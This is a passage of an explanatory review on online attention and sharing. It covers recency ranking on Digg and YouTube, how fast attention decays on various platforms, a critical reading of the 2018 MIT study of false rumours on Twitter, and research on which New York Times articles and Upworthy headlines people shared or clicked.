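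The best rule also depends on the period over which clicks are counted. The greedy rule is by definition the best of the three over a single five-minute step, but a longer period favours replacement. A site must therefore decide how much it values clicks next month against clicks now before it can calculate the best order.

Ranking by recency therefore suits material whose appeal fades fast, such as football scores. A guide to repairing a bicycle may be as useful after three years as on its first day, but a newest-first page would push it out of sight within hours. Even for news, the simulation compares orders only by how many diggs they get, not by what the stories are worth.

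### Fresh videos on YouTube

YouTube has a vast back catalogue that competes with new uploads, and its recommendation system built recency into its predictions. Covington and Adams describe the system in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (2016). It picked candidate videos and then ranked them, much as Instagram's does. Their team noted that users prefer fresh videos, "though not at the expense of relevance", as quoted in The Morning Paper's blog summary, *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016). The system judged relevance largely from what a person had watched and searched for, so a taste for recent uploads is compatible with the preference for familiar topics that a later experiment on WeChat found.

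A program trained on past viewing tends to favour the past. To correct this, the engineers added the age of each training example as an input, then set it to zero when making recommendations so that the predictions applied to the present. The predictions then followed the real rise and fall of a video's popularity much more closely. Unlike Digg's fixed order, this method uses data to set how much recency counts.

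Favouring new uploads can also have drawbacks for a platform. *Fresh Content Needs More Attention* (2023) describes a slot reserved for fresh items on a platform with billions of users. The engineers aimed to show more of the new items while keeping the short-term harm to users low. That harm would not arise if people always preferred whatever was newest.

In September 2025, creators reported a drop in views of YouTube Shorts, the site's short videos, according to PPC Land's *YouTube expands A/B testing to include titles alongside thumbnails*. Many suspected that YouTube had begun to favour newer uploads, an explanation covered in Tubefilter's *The YouTube Shorts algorithm appears to have changed to prioritize newer uploads*. The evidence is thin. Search Engine Journal reports that Joos, the analyst who set out the theory, called it unconfirmed, and that some creators had seen no drop. Tim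 Chesney, a creator with two billion views, had seen one, and complained that the change pushed people to "produce more instead of better". Wu and Huberman's simulation could not capture an increase in how much people post, because its stories arrive at the same rate whatever the ranking rule.

### Is attention moving faster?

If interest now fades faster than it did in 2006, the case for ranking by recency is stronger. The best evidence on long-term change comes from *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention* (Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues, 2019), which used 43 billion tweets to track the 50 most popular hashtags in every hour from 2013 to 2016. The average time a hashtag spent in the top 50 fell from 17.5 hours in 2013 to 11.9 hours in 2016. Peaks stayed about as high, but hashtags rose and fell faster.

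Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues found similar acceleration in phrases from books over a century, cinema ticket sales over four decades, Google searches and comments on Reddit. Visits to Wikipedia articles and citations of scientific papers showed almost none. The researchers suggest that popularity matters less in systems people use for knowledge. Since books and cinema also sped up, feed ranking can't be the whole cause.

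The proposed explanation for topics rising and falling faster is that people produce and consume more content. In the mathematical model, topics grow by imitation, become boring as people consume more about them, and compete for limited attention. Raising the rates of production and consumption together makes topics rise and fall faster without changing the height of their peaks, which matches the data. Changing the public's memory or the strength of competition also affects the height of the peaks. The finding concerns how long a topic stays popular across a population, so it does not mean that each person's attention span has shrunk.

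Studies of single posts show that the speed of decay varies widely between platforms. Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023), in *The Half-Life of a Tweet*, estimated that the median tweet gets half its impressions, or appearances on a screen, within about 80 minutes. This is close to Digg's 69 minutes only by coincidence, because the Digg figure does not measure when half the audience has arrived. On the Chinese network Weibo, *User Location Disclosure Fails to Deter Overseas Criticism but Amplifies Regional Divisions* (2025) tracked 94,009 posts from 2022 and found that readership peaked immediately and dropped sharply within four hours.

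YouTube news videos keep drawing views for longer than Digg stories did. In *Half-life of Youtube News Videos*, Sargsyan, Dutta and Pfeffer (2025) followed 48,406 videos from 75 countries. The videos took about seven hours on average to reach half of their first-day views, with national averages ranging from 4 hours in Malta and Taiwan to 15 in Saudi Arabia. These times would be longer if they were based on views over a video's whole life.

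Differences like these could come from how platforms display posts as well as from how fast people lose interest. *Paper Skygest* (2026) found that users of a Bluesky feed of academic papers were much more likely to like or repost items near the top.

Posts by AI agents lose attention in a similar way. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) studied Moltbook, a site modelled on Reddit whose users are AI agents, and found that most posts went quiet within hours. A post's growth in comments, relative to the number it already had, fell roughly in inverse proportion to its age, as on Twitter. They inferred from this that new comments arrive more and more slowly. A steady flow of comments would give the same inverse pattern, but the measured fall was somewhat steeper, so comments did slow as posts aged.

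On TikTok, the speed of decay also varies with the subject. Shin, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Fear Doesn't Go Viral, It Lingers*, compared videos that stoke fear about food with other food videos. A typical fear video took 1.8 days to receive half of its comments, compared with 1.0 days for the others, and the gap remained after they controlled for views, length and year. It almost vanished when they compared videos by the same creator, although few creators had posted both kinds. Viewers may have kept returning to argue, or TikTok's feed may have kept showing the videos to new people because others had shared them. Shin and colleagues could not tell which, because only TikTok has records of when it showed each video to whom.

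## Why false news was retweeted more: Twitter, 2006 to 2017

Wu and Huberman's model of Digg gave every story the same appeal, so it can't explain why one story spreads further than another. The best-known attempt to explain this for true and false stories is Vosoughi, Roy and Aral's study of Twitter, *The spread of true and false news online* (2018). They found that users retweeted false rumours more than true ones, and suggested this was because the false ones were more novel. They measured retweets in a very large dataset, but their test of novelty was much smaller and left out tweets that people saw but did not retweet.

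### Collecting the rumours

The three researchers, all at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), started with six fact-checking websites, including Snopes and PolitiFact. Twitter funded the work and gave them access to its full archive, which they searched for replies that linked to one of the six sites. If a reply to a tweet links to a Snopes article, the tweet probably makes the claim that the article examines, so the article's verdict applies to the tweet. Software compared each tweet with the headline of the linked article, and people checked the doubtful matches. The researchers then looked for other tweets with the same picture, link or text, and collected all the retweets.

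The resulting dataset contained about 126,000 cascades, involving some 3 million people and more than 4.5 million tweets. A cascade is an original tweet and the chain of retweets that descends from it, so ten people who post the same claim independently start ten cascades of one rumour. The cascades belonged to 2,448 rumours, of which the fact-checkers had judged 1,699 false, 490 true and 259 mixed. The six fact-checking sites agreed on 95% to 98% of the rumours that more than one of them had examined. They disagreed over borderline verdicts such as "mixture" and "mostly true".

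"News" in this study means any claim made on Twitter, whether or not a news organisation was involved. Politics was the largest category, with about 45,000 cascades, and urban legends came second. The dataset includes a claim only if a fact-checker investigated it and a Twitter user linked to the result. It therefore leaves out ordinary news reports that nobody questioned, and its "true news" consists largely of doubtful-sounding claims that turned out to be true.

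### How much further false rumours went

Most cascades were a single tweet that no one retweeted. These made up 61% of the false cascades and 75% of the true ones. But some false rumours spread very widely, and the supplement's totals give an average of about 43 people per false cascade and 8 per true one. The largest false cascade involved 46,895 people and the largest true one 1,649.

The paper's best-known figure is that the truth took about six times as long as falsehood to reach 1,500 people, counting only those who tweeted or retweeted the rumour. Many more may have seen it. The largest true cascade had only 1,649 people, so very few true cascades can have reached 1,500, and the sixfold figure is much less certain than the size of the dataset suggests.

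The researchers compared the full distributions of true and false cascades using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. For any quantity, this is the largest difference between the shares of the two groups that exceed the same level. For cascade size, it was 0.134. That gap occurs at the first retweet. According to the supplement, 38.6% of false tweets and 25.2% of true ones were retweeted at least once, a difference of 13.4 percentage points. The result therefore mainly reflects whether anyone retweeted a tweet at all.

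Vosoughi and colleagues also estimated how falsehood affected the odds of a retweet, controlling for the original tweeter's followers, activity, account age, verified status and the number of accounts they followed. The odds were 1.71 times as high for a false rumour as for a true or mixed one. The paper describes this as 70% more likely, but odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so this is accurate only when retweets are rare. If people retweet a true rumour 1% of the time, odds 1.71 times as high mean they retweet a false one 1.7% of the time. If they retweet a true rumour 20% of the time, they retweet a false one 30% of the time, which is only 50% more often.

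People who spread false rumours had fewer followers, followed fewer people, were less active and had newer accounts than people who spread true ones. Their reach therefore can't explain why false rumours were retweeted more.

### Student fact-checkers and bots

Fact-checkers may prefer to investigate false claims that are spreading fast, which would make false news seem to spread faster than it does. To test for this, three undergraduates checked rumours that none of the six fact-checking websites had covered. Software scanned about 3 million English-language tweets from the second half of 2016 and flagged 300 stories that were spreading. The students discarded 131 that were not rumours or that a fact-checker had already examined. The other 169 had produced 13,240 cascades. The students worked without knowing of each other, and all three gave the same verdict on 90% of the cascades.

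False rumours again spread further in the students' sample. 27% of the false tweets and 16% of the true ones received a retweet, and the largest false cascade included 1,565 people, compared with 128 for the largest true one. The fact-checkers' choices therefore can't account for the whole difference. Vosoughi and colleagues acknowledged that this sample has its own bias, because the software could find only stories that had already begun to spread.

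The researchers also tested whether bots, which are accounts run by programs, were responsible. A detection program scored how likely each account was to be a bot, and the main analysis left out the 13% of accounts that scored at least 0.5. Adding them back increased the spread of true and false rumours in similar proportions, so Vosoughi and colleagues concluded that humans were the cause of the difference. They also tried lower cut-offs, which remove more accounts, and reported that all their findings held. False rumours did still lead, but the supplement's counts show that the lead shrank a lot:

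| Share of accounts removed as likely bots | False tweets with a retweet | True tweets with a retweet | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.1% | 31.9% | 16.2 |
| 13% (main analysis) | 38.6% | 25.2% | 13.4 |
| 27% | 26.0% | 20.6% | 5.5 |
| 54% | 25.5% | 19.3% | 6.3 |

It is unlikely that half of these accounts were bots, so the lower cut-offs must remove many real people. The table therefore doesn't prove that bots created the gap, but it suggests that much of the gap came from accounts that behaved somewhat like bots, whether or not a person ran them.

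### How the researchers measured novelty

Vosoughi and colleagues ruled out differences between users as the explanation, then looked at differences between the rumours. They cited Itti and Baldi's eye-tracking experiment as evidence that novelty attracts attention, and added that new information helps people make decisions and gives whoever shares it the status of being "in the know". Their test measured how novel the rumours were to users.

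The researchers took a random sample of 4,769 users, of whom 3,870 had retweeted a false rumour and 899 a true one. They also drew 24,577 tweets that accounts these users followed had posted in the 60 days before the retweet. They then used a topic model, trained on 10 million English-language tweets, to describe every tweet as a mixture of 200 topics. A topic is a group of words that tend to appear together, such as "goal", "league" and "striker". Finally, they calculated how far each rumour's mixture was from the mixture in the earlier tweets by accounts the user followed.

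They measured this distance in three ways, all of which give zero when the mixtures are identical. Information uniqueness is 1 minus the cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical mixtures and 0 for mixtures with no topic in common. For KL divergence, they averaged the results in both directions so that the order of the mixtures did not matter. For the Bhattacharyya distance, they multiplied the two shares of each topic, took the square root, added up the results and took the negative logarithm of the total. The table applies each measure to the earlier example of a user whose past posts are 80% sport and 20% politics, and its last column gives the study's results for false and true rumours.

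| Measure | Post that is 70% sport, 30% politics | Post that is 20% sport, 80% politics | Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, false against true rumours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information uniqueness | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.457 |
| KL divergence | 0.04 bits | 1.2 bits | 0.433 |
| Bhattacharyya distance | 0.007 | 0.22 | 0.415 |

A statistic of 0.457 means that at some level of uniqueness, the share of false rumours above that level was 45.7 percentage points higher than that of true ones. For example, 70% of the false rumours might have been above it and 24% of the true ones. This is a large difference, more than three times the gap in cascade size. The agreement between the three measures adds little support, though, because the researchers calculated them all from the same topic mixtures.

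The sample contained about five earlier tweets per user, which is a very rough guide to what each user had seen. Someone who follows 300 accounts that each post five times a day could have seen 90,000 tweets in 60 days. Users may also have missed some of the five, since the researchers knew only that accounts they followed had posted them.

This novelty measure, like any based on topic mixtures, compares subjects, so it misses surprising claims about familiar subjects. The test did not hold subject constant, so false rumours may have scored higher only because they dealt with more unusual subjects.

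### Did novelty cause the retweets?

Even a perfect measure of each rumour's novelty would not have settled whether novelty led users to retweet false news more. According to the supplement, the researchers measured novelty only for rumours that users had retweeted, not for rumours that the same users saw and ignored. Their regression of retweeting on falsehood and user characteristics also left out novelty.

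The study therefore provides evidence that false rumours were more novel and that people retweeted them more, but it did not directly test whether people retweeted novel rumours more. False rumours might, for example, have spread more only because they were also funnier than true ones.

Vosoughi and colleagues cautioned that "we cannot claim that novelty causes retweets" and that there may be other reasons why false news does better. But in the same sentence they state that people are more likely to retweet novel information, which their results do not establish.

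The researchers' second piece of evidence came from replies to 18,645 of the false rumour cascades and 3,499 of the true ones. They matched the words in these replies to a dictionary that links about 140,000 English words to eight emotions. Replies to false rumours contained more words expressing surprise (a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic of 0.205) and disgust (0.102). Replies to true ones contained more words expressing sadness, anticipation, joy and trust, though these differences were smaller (0.037 to 0.061).

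The surprise in the replies fits the novelty explanation and reflects what people felt, but the people who replied were not necessarily the people who retweeted. Someone who writes "I can't believe this" may be expressing disbelief. Replies to false rumours contained 13% more words of disagreement than replies to true ones, though such words were rare. Science News noted that some people may also have retweeted stories with comments debunking them. The researchers left out quote tweets, in which a user adds a comment to someone else's tweet, so this probably affected few of the retweets they counted.

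### Cascades of the same size have the same shape

Vosoughi and colleagues reported that falsehood spread farther, "deeper" and more "virally" than the truth. Depth is the number of steps from the original tweet to the last retweet. Structural virality is the average number of steps between any two people in the cascade of retweets. If 100 people retweet a celebrity directly, the average is about 2. If the same tweet passes along a single chain of 101 people, the average is 34. The truth took about 20 times as long as falsehood to reach a depth of 10, which seems to indicate that false news spreads from person to person, while true news spreads from large accounts.

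*Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (Juul and Ugander, 2021) showed that most of this apparent difference comes from size. Large cascades tend to be deeper than small ones regardless of topic, and false cascades were larger. When Juul and Ugander compared true and false cascades of equal size in the same data, the differences in shape almost vanished. Matching on size does not always remove such differences, since cascades of videos, pictures, news and petitions still differed in shape after the same adjustment.

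The remaining explanation is that false news is more infectious, meaning that each person who shares it prompts more people to share it, on average. A small advantage in infectiousness can produce a large difference in cascade size. In the simplest model of a spreading rumour, if each person who shares it prompts R more people to share, and R is below 1, the average cascade has 1/(1 − R) people. An R of 0.88 gives about 8 people and an R of 0.977 gives about 43, so a difference in R of only about 11% would produce the average sizes on Twitter. Real cascades are more uneven than this model allows, but a modest difference in appeal could be enough.

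Juul and Ugander's result weakens the case for warning people about posts that have passed through many people, which could slow false news if it spread mainly through long chains of users. Stanford News, in *The best way to counter fake news is to limit person-to-person spread*, quotes Ugander as saying that such warnings, or limits on large accounts, would slow true and false news equally. He preferred measures that make people less likely to share false news in particular, such as asking them to think about accuracy first. The work did not explain why people are more likely to share false news. *A Re-Conceptualization of Online Misinformation Diffusion* (2022) argues that people pass on news for the same social reasons that they gossip, so true and false stories should spread in the same way. It also raises the possibility, close to the novelty explanation, that false stories spread faster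 because they are more unusual or striking.

The shapes are also uncertain, because Twitter's data credit every retweet to the original author. If Alice posts a tweet, Bob retweets it and Carol sees it through Bob and retweets it too, the data show both of them retweeting Alice. Vosoughi and colleagues used lists of followers to infer the path, so if Carol followed Bob but not Alice, they assumed that she got the tweet from Bob. But Carol may have found it another way, such as by searching.

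DeVerna and colleagues (2024), in *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics*, reconstructed 40,839 of the study's cascades under different assumptions. They gave each earlier sharer a probability of being the source:

p = γ × (share of followers) + (1 − γ) × (share based on recency)

The probability that an earlier sharer is the source of a retweet combines two shares. The first is that person's followers as a fraction of all the earlier sharers' followers. The second is larger the more recently the person shared the tweet. The researcher chooses γ, between 0 and 1, to set how much followers count relative to recency. Suppose Alice has 9,000 followers and tweeted an hour ago, Bob has 1,000 and retweeted her a minute ago, and Carol now retweets the same tweet. If only followers count, the probability that Alice is Carol's source is 90%. If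 only recency counts, the source is almost certainly Bob. With γ at 0.5, the probabilities are about 45% for Alice and 55% for Bob.

These choices greatly change the reconstructed shape of a large cascade. Giving more weight to recency made cascades deeper and narrower, and different settings often produced very different cascades from the same retweets. DeVerna and colleagues do not claim that their method is more accurate, because nobody outside the platforms has a record of the true paths, and even the platforms must guess the path when someone has seen a tweet several times. The problem affects claims about depth, breadth and structural virality, but not cascade size, because the number of people who retweeted something doesn't depend on where each of them found it.

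### Other samples give different results

The finding that false news was retweeted more can reverse when the sample is chosen differently. In January 2021 Twitter launched a pilot of Birdwatch, now called Community Notes, in which volunteers wrote notes on whether tweets were misleading. Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2022), in *Diffusion of Community Fact-Checked Misinformation on Twitter*, collected 15,256 tweets that received notes in the first year or so. Tweets that volunteers judged misleading averaged 1,478 retweets, compared with 2,478 for those judged not misleading. After they controlled for followers, account age, verified status, tone and date, misleading tweets had 36.62% fewer retweets. Few Twitter users could see the notes during the pilot, so the notes are very unlikely to have caused the difference.

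The volunteers chose very different tweets from those in the 2018 study. The accounts that posted the Birdwatch tweets had on average about 40 times as many followers as the accounts in the earlier data, and Twitter had verified 49% of them, compared with 2%. The volunteers judged only 872 tweets, or 5.7%, not misleading. People rarely write a note confirming that a tweet is fine, and they may do it mostly for prominent tweets that others have attacked. That would make the "not misleading" group unusually popular. Drolsbach and Pröllochs do not claim that their sample represents misinformation in general any better than the fact-checkers' sample does.

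The "misleading" label was also less reliable than a professional verdict. In a survey of seven people, participants at least somewhat agreed with 73% of the notes they saw. The result also varied by type. Tweets with manipulated media or satire received more retweets than those judged not misleading.

The average "not misleading" tweet in Birdwatch had more retweets than the largest true cascade in the 2018 study. The years and accounts differ, but the comparison shows that the true rumours in that study were retweeted far less than the most popular true tweets on the platform. False rumours spread further than the doubtful-sounding true claims that fact-checkers investigated, but this does not show that false news spreads further than true news in general.

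Vosoughi and colleagues discuss an earlier study of about 4,000 rumours on Facebook, in which true rumours received more shares each and cascades of true and false rumours had similar depths. They reply that the study was much smaller than theirs and did not cover the growth of false news after 2013. *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media* also found that early tweets supporting unconfirmed rumours received more retweets when the rumours later proved true.

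If different tweets start to receive notes, that can even look like a change in behaviour. Chuai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?*, found that engagement with fact-checked tweets fell after Twitter opened the notes to users worldwide. The fall disappeared when they looked only at authors whose tweets had received notes both before and after the rollout, so at least part of it came from volunteers checking tweets by different people.

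### Later tests of the novelty explanation

Goebel, Susmann and colleagues (2024) provide the most direct test in *Belief-consistent information is most shared despite being the least surprising*. Like Barto and colleagues, they distinguish novelty from surprise, since new evidence for what someone already believes is novel but unsurprising.

They began with 223 tweets about political events from outlets such as Reuters and the Associated Press, and found that tweets posted soon after an event received more retweets than later ones. They treated this as evidence that people share novel information, but the timing of a tweet measures recency rather than novelty. Goebel and colleagues also point out that Twitter may have shown recent tweets to more people.

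They then ran two experiments in which they controlled what people had seen. The participants, 226 students and 301 online workers, played a newspaper editor's assistant. They read evidence that risk-taking makes people better or worse firefighters, or that a country should or should not join the European Union. Next they received an update with two pieces of information, which either supported or contradicted what they had read. The information was new to some participants and repeated what others had just seen. Participants chose which pieces to pass on to the editor.

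In both experiments, participants found information that contradicted their new belief more surprising, but were more likely to pass on information that supported it. Whether the information was new or repeated had no detectable effect on surprise or sharing. This is only weak evidence that novelty does not matter, because participants did not rate the new information as more novel than the repeated information. They may not have noticed that it was new.

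The finding about surprise is stronger, since participants clearly noticed the contradictions, and it goes against the idea that surprise makes people share. But the instructions may have encouraged this result. The assistants had to send the editor enough to understand the conclusion, and supporting evidence suits that purpose. People on social media have other motives, such as amusing their friends or looking well informed.

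Several studies suggest that familiarity makes people more willing to share. In the experiments in *The illusory truth effect leads to the spread of misinformation*, participants shared statements they had seen before more often than new ones, whether or not they were true. The effect was small, and participants' preference for sharing true statements was much stronger. In the four studies in *Why do people spread false information online?*, the second-best predictor of whether people said they would share a false post was how likely they thought they were to have seen it before. This held even after allowing for how much they believed it. Both results conflict with a simple preference for novelty, though what people say or do in a survey may differ from what they do on Twitter.

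Accuracy may also matter more than novelty. *Endogenous Attention and the Spread of False News (Extended Cut)* (2024) cites experiments by Chen, Pennycook and Rand, who found that sharing is driven by how accurate a post seems, how strongly it evokes feelings, and how familiar it is, with accuracy having the largest effect. The paper also cites work by Pennycook and others, who argue that people share false news largely because they are not thinking about accuracy at the time. In their experiments, including one on Twitter, prompting people to consider accuracy improved the quality of what they then shared. On this view, novelty could still help false news spread by distracting people from whether it is true, even if they don't value novelty for its own sake.

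*The Game Theory of Fake News* (2021) objects that if people simply liked novelty, they would engage more with false stories than with true ones on both fake-news and mainstream sites. Its engagement data did not show this pattern. The difference between the two kinds of site suggests that the publisher's behaviour, or the readers a site attracts, also matters.

Other research gives novelty a more indirect role. *Truth, Lies, and Social Ties* (2024), an economic model of sharing, assumes that people want to look capable and that false news usually surprises its audience. Sharing a surprising story may then make someone appear well informed, at least until others discover that it is false. The revised paper cites 2025 research that found the wish to signal ability was the most important motive for sharing news on Twitter. This explanation resembles the "in the know" argument in the 2018 paper.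 If it is right, the novelty that matters is novelty to the sharer's followers, which Vosoughi and colleagues did not measure.

Some explanations for the spread of false news don't involve novelty. *Mechanisms of True and False Rumor Sharing in Social Media* (2022) found that false rumours gained more retweets as their cascades grew deeper, and attributed this to herding, or sharing something because others have. Kauk, Kreysa and Schweinberger (2025), in *Large-scale analysis of fact-checked stories on Twitter reveals graded effects of ambiguity*, studied about 2 million tweets on 123 fact-checked stories and found that whether a story reappeared depended partly on how ambiguous and how false it was. A story that keeps coming back is already familiar to many of its readers, so novelty is unlikely to explain its return.

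### Outrage as a rival explanation

False stories may also spread because they provoke outrage, which is anger at something a person considers morally wrong. Even a familiar claim can provoke it, such as another accusation against a politician the reader already dislikes. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, concludes that misinformation exploits outrage online at the expense of accuracy. It also cites a review in which 14 of 15 studies found that health misinformation used more emotional arguments and rhetoric than factual information did.

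Chuai and Zhao found that false news spread further when more anger was associated with it. *Distractions, analytical thinking and falling for fake news*, a survey of the psychological research, cites this result alongside a finding that readers grow sceptical of news written in angry language. A calmly worded accusation that makes readers angry may therefore spread further than an angry rant.

Other evidence for the role of outrage is about users and does not show why particular posts spread. *Measuring exposure to misinformation from political elites on Twitter* found that users more exposed to false claims from politicians and other prominent figures expressed more moral outrage and used more toxic language in their own tweets. Exposure might make people angrier, or angry people might choose to follow such figures.

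The results of the 2018 study can't show whether false news was retweeted more because of outrage or because of novelty. The text gives test results for six emotions in the replies, but not for anger. Disgust, which is close to outrage, was more common in replies to false rumours, but the difference was only half as large as the difference in surprise.

If surprise drives sharing, a politician's supporters should share a damaging claim about them more than opponents do, because supporters should find it more surprising. If outrage drives sharing, opponents should share it more, because they should be readier to feel outraged. The Twitter data from Goebel and colleagues are closer to the second pattern. The researchers placed users on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative) according to the politicians those users followed. Users who retweeted tweets favourable to liberals averaged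 0.29, and those who retweeted tweets favourable to conservatives averaged 0.36. In a second set of tweets, the averages were 0.26 and 0.38. People tended to share what suited their side, which is hard to reconcile with surprise driving sharing, although it could reflect loyalty as easily as anger.

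## Which articles and headlines people choose: The New York Times and Upworthy

The novelty test by Vosoughi and colleagues left out rumours that people saw and ignored. *What Makes Online Content Viral?* (Berger and Milkman, 2012) recorded every article on the *New York Times* website, including those that readers didn't share, and measured how surprising each one was, among other qualities. But it still compared different articles, which vary in many ways. Upworthy, a website known for its headlines, ran thousands of tests that randomly assigned visitors different headlines for the same story. The two sources give different results about which emotions attract people, partly because one records sharing and the other records clicks.

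### What New York Times readers emailed

Jonah Berger and Katherine Milkman, of the University of Pennsylvania, used a program that visited The New York Times home page every 15 minutes from 30 August to 30 November 2008. It recorded 6,956 articles, along with the newspaper's list of the articles readers had emailed most in the past 24 hours. One in five of the articles made the list.

Berger and Milkman used software to count the positive and negative words in every article, but relied on people to judge surprise. They drew a random sample of 2,566 articles, and three people rated each one from 1 ("not at all" surprising) to 5 ("extremely"). Other groups of three rated awe, anger, anxiety, sadness, interest and practical usefulness. Two articles that scored highly for surprise were about a restaurateur who runs marathons and about chickens on the streets of East Harlem. The ratings measure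 something closer to surprise than to novelty, since most readers know about both chickens and Harlem but do not expect to find them together. They also depend on what the raters expected, which may differ from what the readers who emailed the articles expected.

Prominent articles get more readers and so more chances to be emailed. Berger and Milkman therefore controlled for how long each article spent in each of seven areas of the home page, and for its section and page in the printed paper. They also controlled for the article's length, reading difficulty, day and time of publication, and the author's fame and gender. The table gives the effect of each quality for an article one standard deviation above average. For surprise, one standard deviation is almost one point on the five-point scale. The estimates in the last column also control for the article's subject, such as science or sport.

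| Quality | Change in the chance of making the list | Coefficient | Coefficient, controlling for subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | +34% | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Awe | +30% | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Practical usefulness | +30% | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Interest | +25% | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Anxiety | +21% | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Surprise | +14% | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Sadness | −16% | −0.17 | −0.12 |

An article with an average chance of about 20% would rise to about 23% if it were more surprising, and to about 27% if it provoked more anger. The extra surprise had roughly the same effect as another 1.2 hours as the lead story on the home page, and the extra anger had the same effect as another 2.9 hours.

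Surprise looks like a minor influence in the first two columns but a larger one in the last, which compares articles on the same subject. There its coefficient rises above that of practical usefulness and comes close to those of anger and awe, and the differences are well within the margin of error. Surprising articles were probably more common in sections whose articles readers emailed less, and useful ones in sections whose articles they emailed more. The model also holds interest and awe constant. If a story about chickens in Harlem is interesting because it is surprising, that effect is counted under interest, so the figure for surprise may be too low. It could equally be too high because of some quality the raters did not score.

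Most of this sharing was between people who knew each other. In a survey of 343 readers, 82% had most recently shared an article with a friend or relative. Berger and Milkman also looked at the articles that bloggers wrote about most. They found that anger and interest still improved an article's chances of being in this group, while practical usefulness slightly reduced them. They do not list surprise among the qualities that helped.

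### Three small experiments on emotion

To test whether emotion itself makes people share, Berger and Milkman had participants read one of two versions of a story and rate from 1 to 7 how likely they were to share it. Forty-nine people read about a sausage company's new spokesman. The average was 3.97 when the company chose a rabbi, which was funny because the sausages were pork, and 2.92 when it chose a farmer. Forty-five people read about an airline that damaged a band's guitars. The average was 5.71 when the airline refused to pay and 3.37 when it offered to help.

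The third experiment used a sad story about a woman relearning how to grip after an injury. The 47 participants rated how likely they were to share it, and the average was 2.39 when she had been hurt in the attacks of 11 September 2001 and 3.80 when she had fallen down the stairs at her office. Berger and Milkman explain all three results by arousal, meaning how energised a person feels. Amusement and anger raise it and sadness lowers it, and participants' ratings of their own energy accounted statistically for much of the difference in sharing.

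None of the experiments were designed to vary surprise. The first probably varied it anyway, since a rabbi advertising pork is far more surprising than a farmer advertising it, and the result can't separate the effect of surprise from that of amusement. The samples were small, and participants only said what they would do. The two versions also described different events, so the experiments cannot show what a publisher gains by describing the same event differently.

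### How Upworthy tested its headlines

Eli Pariser, who had written *The Filter Bubble*, a book about personalised feeds, founded Upworthy with Peter Koechley in 2012 to draw large audiences to "stuff that matters". *The Upworthy Research Archive, a time series of 32,487 experiments* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) describes how the site tested headlines. Editors wrote several "packages" for a story, each with a headline and an image. When someone opened a page, software picked one package at random and displayed it beside or below the article. The site ran one test at a time and counted how many visitors saw each package and how many clicked on it. Editors watched the counts, stopped the test when they were satisfied, and usually published the winner.

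The Upworthy archive covers January 2013 to April 2015 and records 538 million assignments of visitors to packages, with 8.2 million clicks, a click rate of about 1.5%. It does not contain the images, so the cleanest comparisons are between headlines that appeared with the same image.

Random assignment failed for part of this period. According to Matias (2024), a service that stored copies of pages to handle heavy traffic probably showed everyone the same package for a while, then switched everyone to the next. People who saw different headlines therefore visited at different times, and might have differed in other ways. The fault probably affected 22% of the tests, between June 2013 and January 2014. Seven research teams that had published work using the archive repeated their analyses without those tests, and none of their findings changed materially.

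In a sound test, a difference in clicks too large to be luck must come from the headline. The test doesn't show which part of the headline was responsible, because editors did not change one feature at a time. A headline containing the word "heartbreaking" might also be longer than its rivals or reveal less of the story. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026), which uses 417 Upworthy tests comparing a question headline with a non-question headline, therefore describes the difference as the effect of a question headline as a whole. Studies of thousands of tests estimate the effect of particular words by adjusting for other features, but only those that researchers think to measure.

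### Negative words and private clicks

In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) committed to their hypotheses before they received the main data, then analysed 12,448 Upworthy tests with 53,699 headlines. For a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes, so one more negative word would raise the average click rate from 1.39% to about 1.42%. Visitors clicked more on negative headlines even though Upworthy presented itself as a positive news outlet.

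The effect of one negative word is too small to see in a single test. The average headline received about 52 clicks, so a negative word added roughly one click, while luck would typically change the count by about seven. Headlines for the same story often differed by much more than this. In a test about a girl and some cartoons, 1.10% of visitors clicked a headline in which the writer claimed to have known which cartoon she would pick, "But It Still Crushed Me", while 0.60% clicked one that called her remarks "incredibly troubling". Both headlines contained negative words, so most of the gap must come from other factors, including luck.

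The results for particular emotions differ from those at the *New York Times*. Words associated with sadness raised clicks, those associated with fear lowered them, and those associated with anger had no detectable effect. Robertson and colleagues suggest that the results differ because clicking is private and sharing is public. A person may read a sad story alone but hesitate to send it to a friend, while an angry post can show others which side the sender is on. This is plausible, but the two studies also measured emotion differently. Berger and Milkman's raters judged how a whole article would make people feel, while Robertson and colleagues counted words in headlines, and a word like "afraid" in a headline may not make readers feel fear.

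Robertson and colleagues examined four further emotions, including surprise. They report an effect only for anticipation, which reduced clicks. But their word list agreed poorly with human judgements of these emotions, so the lack of a reported effect for surprise is weak evidence that it makes no difference.

### Long headlines and simple words

In the same analysis of Upworthy headlines, a headline one standard deviation longer had about 4% higher odds of a click, compared with 1.5% for a similar increase in the share of negative words. *Linguistic effects on news headline success* also found that longer headlines did better, as did those using "I", "she" or "they", while those using "we" did worse. Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption*, studied 43,932 headlines and concluded that negative wording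 and references to social groups independently add to clicks. Banerjee and Urminsky (2025), in *The Language That Drives Engagement*, compared the effects of a wide range of language cues with the predictions of earlier research and industry advice. The cues did affect clicks, but often not in the predicted direction.

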